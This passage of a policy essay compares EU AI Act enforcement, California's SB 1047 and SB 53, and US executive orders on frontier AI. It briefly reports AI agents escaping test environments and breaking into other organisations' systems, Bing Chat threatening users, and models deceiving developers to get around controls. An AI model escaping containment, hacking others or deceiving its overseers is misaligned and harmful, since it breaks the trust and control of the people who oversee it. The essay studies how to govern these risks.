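- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against cyberattack.

None of this amounts to a licence. The company does not need the Commission's approval before it releases a model.

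### The parts meant to keep pace

A numerical threshold in a law can quickly become outdated, so legislators gave the Commission several ways to adapt. It can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The criteria in *Recital 111* include how many people use the model, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use. The Commission must also amend the threshold when necessary and add benchmarks for capability, which it does through "delegated acts" that do not require a new law.

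The Commission describes the threshold as "currently under review" in *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. One reason to lower it is that better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, but cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, because more companies can exceed it with unremarkable models. The threshold has not changed so far, even though the EU amended other parts of the Act in July 2026.

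A scientific panel of 60 independent experts watches for dangers that officials miss. Under *Article 90*, it may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or qualifies as a systemic-risk model. A majority of the panel's members must support an alert before it is sent, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The panel can't demand documents from a company, but it can ask the Commission to do so.

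The AI Office can then evaluate the model under *Article 92*, either because the company's documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission set the details in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission's testers may ask for source code, model weights and every level of access the company's employees have. They can require the company to switch off logging that would reveal what they are testing. On paper, they have far closer access than Britain's institute usually gets.

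The EU's Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, deals with the daily work of compliance. Independent experts drafted its chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. A developer that does not sign must still show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its legal duties. This arrangement keeps technical detail out of the Act, where it would be harder to correct.

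### From an alert to a corrective measure

A hypothetical case shows how these powers work together. Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^24 operations, well below the threshold, and sells it in Europe. Researchers then find that the model, given ordinary software tools, can break into corporate networks as reliably as the leading models.

1. At least 31 of the panel's 60 members vote to send an alert, which sets out the facts and their reasons.
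2. The AI Office informs the AI Board, where member states are represented, and asks the company for its test records. The company has to supply them.
3. The Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk because of its autonomy and use of tools.
4. The records show that the company never tested the model with those tools. After consulting the Board, the AI Office demands access, and independent experts find that the safeguards are easy to defeat.
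5. The AI Office opens a "structured dialogue". If the company offers an adequate fix, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.
6. If the company refuses, the Commission can request specific safeguards, or ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, under *Article 93*. A company that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €300 million if that turnover is €10 billion. It gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings first.

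The law leaves most of the timetable to the Commission. If the vote took two weeks, the records three, the designation four, the evaluation six and the dialogue three, the fix would arrive after 18 weeks. The British institute estimates that open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up in hacking ability, so the process could use up most of that time. Even a prompt recall would come too late if the company had published the weights.

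In urgent cases, the Commission can act faster by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. But it needs evidence of danger and initial evidence that the company has broken the Act, and the company could argue that it had broken no rule before its model was designated.

### Training compute as a measure of danger

Critics object that training compute is a poor proxy for danger, because a large model may be harmless and a small one may still have a dangerous ability. Training also becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, an ability that once took 10^25 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later, far below the threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons discusses DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for getting strong results with modest computing power, as a reason to reconsider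 the measure. The Act also doesn't count the compute a finished model uses to produce an answer.

The compute threshold is meant only as a first filter. Recital 111 calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and describes the threshold as an initial one. Because companies plan their training runs, they can know that a model will exceed the threshold before it exists, whereas a test score requires a model to test. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so officials can learn of it before testing is possible.

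This answers the complaint about harmless large models well, since their developers can contest the presumption. It works less well for dangerous small models. The Commission can designate them, but someone has to notice them first, and their developers have no clear threshold for when to come forward. The filter therefore works best on the few large companies that officials already know about. How well the EU handles the rest depends on the panel, outside researchers and the AI Office's own testing.

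### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission had already been holding technical discussions with developers about compliance, and it said these would remain its "first tool of choice" after it gained its new powers.

The AI Office nonetheless sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported them on 26 August. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor models after release. Mondaq reports that the other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published proper summaries of their training data nor joined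 the informal discussions.

The documents were titled "Simple request for information", but developers of general-purpose models must answer them, because under *Article 91* they "shall supply the information requested". They can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. In some other parts of the Act, companies may decline to answer a simple request.

The Commission's tone then hardened as it learned more about AI agents that had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), he added that the Commission could even recall models.

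On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions, this time about the incidents themselves. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Portuguese journalists that the Office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports her saying that all the companies had answered the August requests and that the Commission was analysing their replies.

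*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) described the AI Office as already investigating the two companies. Virkkunen was more cautious, saying that the first step is always to request information and that opening an investigation is "also possible". The published accounts mention no model evaluation, corrective measure or fine.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and the agents escaped during tests. But Article 55 covers risks that stem from "the development" of a model, and Virkkunen maintains that the rules apply throughout a model's life. If the narrow reading prevails, the AI Office will have the least authority over models that companies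 have not yet released.

### Staff and technical capacity

Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to official figures in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff, though it has no law to enforce. The two counts may use different categories, but the European team looks small for its task. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

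The AI Office can supplement its staff with panel members and hired experts, and it has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, which suggests that in September it was not yet fully equipped to use the access the law gives it.

### What the law secures and what it leaves unsolved

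Legal powers improve on voluntary access mainly by letting the regulator punish a company that stops cooperating. When Anthropic left Britain's institute out of its testing of Mythos 5.1, the institute had no legal remedy. The AI Office could fine a developer that refused access to a model on the European market. It can also demand information that companies would rather keep private, and require a fix when testing finds a serious problem. These powers make premise 6, that government will use its lead time, more plausible in Europe than in Britain. But the Commission can choose not to use them, whatever a test finds.

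The Act does not provide for the AI Office to routinely test every model before release, so voluntary access can still come earlier, as it did with Mythos Preview. A developer could also keep a model out of Europe, which would weaken the Commission's power over it. A company that did this would lose revenue from a large market, but that might not deter a government that wants to keep a model to itself.

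Legal duties also can't produce information that nobody has. Companies must report serious incidents, and Virkkunen said they had filed reports. But she acknowledged in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

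## California's frontier AI bills and the dispute over how much evidence to require

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed at AI models more advanced than any then known to exist. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later and called for an approach based on evidence. The scholars he asked for advice replied, in effect, that evidence includes well-founded predictions of harm. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53. Newsom and SB 1047's supporters agreed that the state should prepare before people got hurt, but disagreed about how much officials had to know before they could impose requirements on companies. The EU had already adopted "reasonably foreseeable" as its standard.

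### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and cost more than $100 million. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024), the bill also covered modifications of such models if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

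From 2027 a state agency would have reset the computing thresholds every year, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold, apart from adjustments for inflation. As computing got cheaper, increasingly powerful models could have been trained for less than $100 million and so fallen outside the law. If a training run cost $120 million and prices then halved, the next company to do the same run would pay $60 million, and its equally capable model would not be covered.

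The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, caused either by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or by a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition covered other harms of similar gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is close to the test that Anderljung and colleagues had proposed a year earlier.

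Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. The developer would also have needed an outside audit every year from 2026. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. Theft of a model's weights, or a model acting without a user's request, would have counted as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

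SB 1047 would also have created a Board of Frontier Models with nine members, including experts in weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of infrastructure. No member could have had a financial interest in a company that the board regulated. The board would have approved the thresholds, audit rules and guidance that the state agency drafted, giving it a say over binding rules that Britain's institute lacks. It would not have tested or licensed models. The attorney general would have enforced the law and could have sought penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. These penalties would have applied only when a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

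A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called the requirements "not onerous", partly because they reached only models costing over $100 million. That assessment was fair for most startups but less reassuring for companies that publish their models' weights, because they had to take reasonable care over copies that other people had modified.

### The veto

In his message of 29 September 2024, Newsom (2024) made three main complaints about the bill. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones, so a law about large ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill took no account of whether people used a model in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. His third complaint was that regulation had to rest on "empirical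 evidence and science", including an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He nonetheless agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

These complaints call for different remedies. If small models are dangerous too, the law should cover more models, as the EU's does by letting the Commission designate models below its threshold. If the evidence of danger is too thin, the law should probably demand less of everyone. The complaint about settings makes sense for biased hiring software, where the harm depends on the use, but a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous in any setting. Zvi argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the state must act while companies are developing such systems, because it cannot enforce limits on what people later do with them. That is right for models with public weights but overstated for models on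 a company's own servers, where the company can watch for misuse and cut off customers.

Newsom's complaint about evidence is harder to dismiss, because no AI model had caused mass casualties, as Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had pointed out in a letter opposing the bill. But he did not say which findings would have satisfied him. He cited the work of the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that California did not control, and neither he nor the bill proposed a state body to do the testing.

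### The case for acting on harms nobody has observed

Newsom asked three people to lead the advisory work: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) in June 2025. The group took no position on any particular bill, but it rejected the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. The group argued that officials can also learn from past cases, simulations, and tests in which experts try to make a system misbehave. It wrote that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive harm.

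The nuclear example is a somewhat too favorable comparison, because physicists could predict what a bomb would do from a well-tested theory. Nobody has a comparable theory of what the next language model will be able to do, and the working group itself called the scientific foundations of modern AI immature. People who make predictions about AI only partly understand how it works, so their predictions deserve less confidence, though they are still evidence.

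Bommasani and colleagues also thought the evidence had grown since the veto. In April 2025 OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and in May Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Both judgments relied heavily on the companies' own tests. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later suggested that such tests may have overstated the danger from beginners.

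The working group's historical cases support some of its conclusions better than others. In the tobacco case, companies concealed what they knew. By the 1950s researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and a 1954 study found a death rate 52 per cent higher among smokers. The companies found the same in private research but paid for public statements that emphasised doubt. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on packets, and weak federal regulation overrode stronger state efforts. Lawsuits eventually forced the companies to share what they knew. In 1998 the four largest settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. The case strongly supports making companies disclose their research, but it gives much less support for acting on unobserved harms, because smokers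 were already dying.

Energy companies provide a closer parallel. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. Researchers at ExxonMobil later modelled global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. These researchers used simulations to identify a harm long before most people could notice it, and independent experts with access to the companies' work might have persuaded governments to act sooner. But climate scientists could check their models against decades of temperature records, while researchers who simulate a loss of control over AI have no comparable record.

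The internet case concerns the timing of regulation. Engineers designed the early network for a small group of users who trusted one another, and by 1976 researchers were warning about weak computer security. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. The authorities prosecuted Morris, but nobody rebuilt the network's foundations, and once businesses depended on it the flaws were very hard to remove. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma. However, openness also helped the internet grow, and stricter rules in the 1970s might have reduced that growth, which weakens the case as an argument for early regulation.

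In all three cases the warnings turned out to be right. Officials who hear a warning about AI can't yet know whether it is right, so they also need to know how often such warnings are wrong. A fairer sample would include the swine flu warning of 1976, when the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. Some commenters on a draft similarly complained that the working group had left out policies that failed. Others objected that AI companies publish far more about safety than tobacco companies ever did. The working group acknowledged that the two industries' motives might differ.

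Its recommendations were more modest than the lessons it drew from history. It favoured more disclosure by developers, legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harm after release, like those for aircraft and vaccines. Voluntary disclosure had left large gaps. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers averaged 31 per cent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for openness about what happens once their models are in use.

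The proposed reporting system would require developers to report certain events and let users report them voluntarily. The list of reportable events would be short at first, because agencies in other fields had received so many trivial reports that they struggled to find the important ones. The working group acknowledged that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, and that the government needs staff to investigate the reports it receives. It partly agreed with Newsom about thresholds, advising that training compute, if used at all, may work best as a first filter.

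### What SB 53 kept

Newsom signed SB 53 a year to the day after his veto. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

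The governments at Bletchley had avoided setting any such threshold. This one, which drafters of federal bills later borrowed, is fairly low. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, so people can take the risk seriously without believing that AI could cause human extinction. But the definition is also narrow. If criminals used AI to commit a thousand separate frauds costing $2 million each, none of the $2 billion in damage would count.

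Developers report "critical safety incidents" to the California Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. They normally have 15 days to report an incident, but must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
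| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Harm to prevent | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Public body | A new Board of Frontier Models to approve rules | The existing Office of Emergency Services to receive reports |
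| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No general ban, but large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of training compute cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |

The most important change for an office meant to learn early may be in what counts as an incident. Under SB 53, developers have to report stolen weights or a loss of control only if it results in death or injury. Even if no one is hurt, they must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Most other near misses go unreported, although the office could learn from them before anyone is hurt.

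SB 53 does better on unreleased models because it requires large developers to regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Britain's institute can only ask for such information, and lawyers dispute whether the EU's powers reach those models. But SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the companies to check the summaries. Two of California's 2026 measures address that gap. SB 813 provides for independent organisations to verify AI safety, and AB 1405 provides for AI auditors to enrol with the state and meet standards of conduct.

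### Waiting for evidence and requiring it

Researchers were having the same argument in more general terms. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani, Li and 15 other scholars wrote that governments should require a high standard of evidence of risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell answered that too high a standard can be self-defeating, because a government that postpones transparency rules for lack of evidence makes that evidence harder to get.

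They argued that the existing evidence is also biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers study what they can measure, so they are more likely to catch a chatbot insulting an ethnic group than subtly associating that group with worse jobs. Many researchers have also worked for large technology companies or taken money from them. And a system can work well for years before a disaster, as the space shuttle Challenger did on nine flights before it broke apart in 1986.

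The Challenger disaster is a better argument for reporting near misses, and for listening to those who report them, than for acting without evidence. Casper and colleagues mention that engineers neglected safety warnings before the last launch, so evidence of danger existed and people discounted it.

Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies, including businesses they had co-founded. They set quotations from opponents of AI regulation beside similar ones from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. Readers should know about such ties, and industries do sometimes ask for more research to delay a law. But people can also make that request honestly, and sometimes the evidence is too weak.

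Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Thin evidence may justify postponing the ban, but it is a reason to require the label. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence about AI, including government institutes, model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of these measures, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a government institute.

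That summer, advocates of evidence-based policy, including all three leaders of the California working group, similarly suggested that when experts disagree about a risk, policymakers should look for ways to generate evidence faster (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*). Beckwith (2025), in *Experts call for science- and evidence-based AI policy*, quotes them as writing that "policy should accelerate evidence generation". Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* adds that governments can help scientists reach a consensus, including on what remains uncertain. This would be valuable, but if a government waited for consensus before acting, anyone who benefits from delay would have a reason to keep disagreeing.

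The two camps are now fairly close, because officials can justify a less costly rule on weaker evidence. Suppose a reporting duty costs developers $20 million a year, a licensing regime costs $2 billion, and either would prevent a $20 billion accident. Reporting is worthwhile if the yearly chance of the accident is above 0.1 per cent, but licensing only if it is above 10 per cent. This example overstates the value of reporting, because a report prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it.

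Casper and colleagues are too relaxed about the burden of process rules. They call the downside of making some companies register unnecessarily "practically negligible". That is reasonable for registration alone, but less obvious for all 15 measures together, which include outside assessments and courts comparing companies' safety documents. They note that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, but smaller ones may not have the staff. Companies might also look less hard for dangers if a plaintiff could later use the findings against them. Lawyers already advise businesses not to write such things down, which is why Casper and colleagues want the law to require risk assessments and expose them to scrutiny. That should help, though it is harder for a regulator to require thorough testing than to require some testing.

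Another problem for Bommasani and his co-authors is that a "high" standard of evidence means little until someone specifies it. For the most extreme risks, only the disaster itself might meet the standard. SB 1047 also shows how a demand for evidence can block more than it should. The bill's ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk was a heavy measure with little evidence behind it, but its incident reporting was a way to gather more evidence. A California governor can't strike out part of an ordinary bill, so Newsom's veto stopped both. Reports under SB 1047 could have started in January 2025, a year before those under SB 53 did, though nobody knows what that year's reports would have contained.

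### Whether safety bodies gain power only after disasters

People who want early action on AI often say that governments usually give safety agencies real power only after a disaster. American drug regulation fits that claim. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, made by dissolving an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Federal law did not require the company to check that the medicine was safe. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize it only for mislabelling, because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not. Congress had been considering a stronger law since 1933 and passed one in 1938, which required companies to give the FDA evidence of safety before they sold a new drug.

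Around 1960, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. It harmed relatively few American children because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, used the 1938 law, which Congress had passed after an earlier disaster, to hold up its approval while she asked for better evidence of safety. Thalidomide led Congress to strengthen the agency again in 1962, but the best-known addition, a requirement to prove that drugs work, had little to do with why thalidomide was dangerous.

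Drug laws also made companies produce evidence that might not otherwise have existed, as Casper and colleagues hope AI laws will. But a drug is much easier to test than a frontier model. It has a fixed composition and a stated purpose, it mostly affects the person who takes it (or, as with thalidomide, her child), and doctors can try it on volunteers. A general-purpose model has countless uses and can harm people who have never used it. Published weights also can't be recalled the way unsold pills can. And lawmakers can learn from a disaster only if it is small enough. The country was able to learn from the 1937 deaths, which were about twice the threshold in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but a permanent loss of control over AI would leave no chance to write a better law.

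Recombinant DNA research, in which scientists combine genes from different organisms, is the best-known counterexample. In July 1974 leading biologists publicly asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments because they feared creating a dangerous microbe. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, set up an advisory committee that October. Scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 to work out precautions, and in June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that required stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous and prohibited a few. No known accident had prompted these measures. The NIH relaxed the rules as researchers gained experience and the dangers seemed smaller than they had feared.

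So governments don't always wait for a disaster, though the committee's powers were limited. The guidelines bound institutions that took NIH money, while private companies followed them voluntarily. The EU's AI Act is a larger exception, because legislators gave the Commission power to recall models before any AI disaster on the scale SB 53 describes had occurred. These few cases can't establish what usually happens, but they fit a narrower claim, that governments will often set up a body to advise, test or collect reports because of a prediction, but are more reluctant to let that body block products before people have died. California, for example, accepted a body that collects reports but rejected a bill that banned risky releases.

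Recombinant DNA research was also easier to restrain than frontier AI is. The researchers raised the alarm themselves, many of them depended on a single funder, and few had much money at stake. Frontier developers raise private capital and would lose customers to rivals if they paused alone. Biologists could study the danger directly by experimenting with weakened microbes in secure laboratories, and within a few years they had good reason to think the danger was small. The research may have been safe all along, in which case the committee did not prevent a disaster.

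## The United States: from the 2023 safety institute to the order of June 2026

The American federal government has changed its approach to preparing for advanced AI twice since 2023, and no disaster prompted either change. President Joe Biden's administration set up a safety institute in 2023. In 2025, Donald Trump's administration revoked the order behind the institute and removed "safety" from its name. In April 2026, a company announced a model that was unusually good at breaking into computers, and within two months Trump signed an order inviting developers to show such models to the government early.

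### The 2023 order and its institute

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. He cited the speed of AI progress as a reason to act and listed dangers ranging from fraud, discrimination and lost jobs to threats to national security. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require developers of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government what they were training, how they protected it and what their safety tests had found.

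The order also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write guidance on testing AI. The department then created the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to do much of that work. The institute based its published strategy on the claims that people will get the benefits of AI only if it is safe, and that making it safe depends on better science. Like its British counterpart, it could not block the release of a model. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give it access to new models, and by the end of that year it had tested one from each company jointly with the British institute.

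### What Trump revoked and what he kept

Trump campaigned on a promise to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). He repealed it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His administration argued that excessive rules would slow American companies down, and three days later he ordered officials to look for policies made under Biden's order that stood in their way.

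These are reasons to regulate less. They are consistent with AI advancing quickly and with the possibility that government might be slow to notice a dangerous ability, so they didn't rule out the need for a testing body. The administration kept the institute, but in June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told it to be industry's main contact in government, test models for risks in hacking, biology and chemical weapons, examine foreign models, and oppose burdensome foreign rules on American companies.

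Much of the technical work therefore continued. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in place, and in September 2025 the centre published an evaluation that found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. Britain had made a similar move from "safety" to "security" four months before Lutnick did.

Ending the reporting duty probably mattered more than renaming the institute. The duty had applied to every developer above the threshold, including any that didn't want to cooperate. Without it, the federal government mostly learned about unreleased models from companies that volunteered the information.

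### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic chose to announce Claude Mythos Preview and said it would withhold the model from general release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the model had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws not yet known to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. It could also work out how to exploit such flaws, which, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explains, greatly reduces the time hackers need to launch an attack. Anthropic gave the model to roughly 50 organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems first.

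The figure of thousands was Anthropic's own, and the company could gain publicity by announcing that its product was too dangerous to sell. But British government testers confirmed that the model was a significant advance in simulated attacks, and Anthropic was giving up sales.

Officials in Washington responded quickly. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on 4 May that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy in the White House, had held two meetings with industry the previous week about models like Mythos Preview. Officials were considering a plan for the Pentagon to test AI before federal, state or local governments used it. The next day, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots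 toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach of innovation without guardrails.

One announcement achieved what years of warnings had not, surely in part because it concerned a model that already existed and had found flaws in software that government departments and banks use every day. Earlier advocates had asked officials to act on what a future model might do. It also mattered that the danger was to national security, which the administration had continued to treat as the government's responsibility. A model equally good at manipulating lonely people, for example, might not have moved the same officials to act.

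The episode is awkward evidence for premise 5, that a public body can gain lead time, because the published accounts attribute the change of policy to Anthropic's announcement, not to a discovery by the government's own testers. There was a head start because Anthropic disclosed what it had and held it back. Anthropic was also an unlikely partner, because shortly before the announcement the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk", a label that bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued.

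### From 90 days to 30

Administration officials then argued publicly for about a month. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models the way the FDA approves medicines. Technology companies and other parts of the White House objected, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. Tom's Hardware reports that an early, unsigned draft of the order would have required review of AI models before release.

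By May the draft order was voluntary. It asked developers to offer their models to the government up to 90 days before release, and industry representatives said such a long window would slow their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May with executives from several companies present, but he called off the signing. On 2 June he signed, without a ceremony, a revised order that shortened the window to 30 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the cut as a compromise between officials who feared attacks and those who feared regulation.

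The White House posted that day, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models." It added that doing so would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation (Fortune, 2026).

### How Executive Order 14409 works

The order's full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its review process has four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects classified networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of AI hacking ability. They also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
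2. A developer can ask the government whether a model, even one still under development, meets that threshold. The NSA's director decides after consulting other officials.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property protect the company.
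4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

Trump also specified that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so the NSA cannot stop a release because of a model's score on the benchmark.

The 30 days in the order's text come before release to the partners, though many accounts describe them as coming before public release. If officials use all 30 days and partners then have the model for another 45, defenders get 75 days before ordinary customers can use it. But the order sets no minimum for the partners' stage, so a company could supply them on day 31 and the public on day 32. The useful lead time depends mostly on how long the developer is willing to wait before public release. The wording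 is also unclear about a developer that plans no partner stage.

The rest of the order assigns officials work to do in that time, which bears on premise 6, that government will use its warning. Trump told the Treasury to work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to form a clearinghouse that would confirm software flaws, decide which to fix first and distribute the repairs. He also told CISA to help small operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. The British founding paper of 2023 had no comparable plan for acting on what testers found.

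Repairs may not keep up. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction*, Megan Stifel argued that the economy runs on insecure technology because of poor incentives, so officials can't simply hand out new models early and hope that everyone patches faster. She has a point, since a hospital that takes six months to install an update gains little from hearing about the flaw 30 days sooner.

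Compared with Biden's order, Trump's demands less and reaches fewer kinds of risk, but it ties scrutiny to measured ability and not to training compute:

| | Order of October 2023 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those above a classified score for hacking ability |
| What developers do | Report training, security measures and test results | Offer access if they wish |
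| Main dangers in view | Weapons, hacking and loss of control, with separate provisions on bias, jobs and privacy | Hacking |
| Leading body | Commerce Department | National Security Agency |

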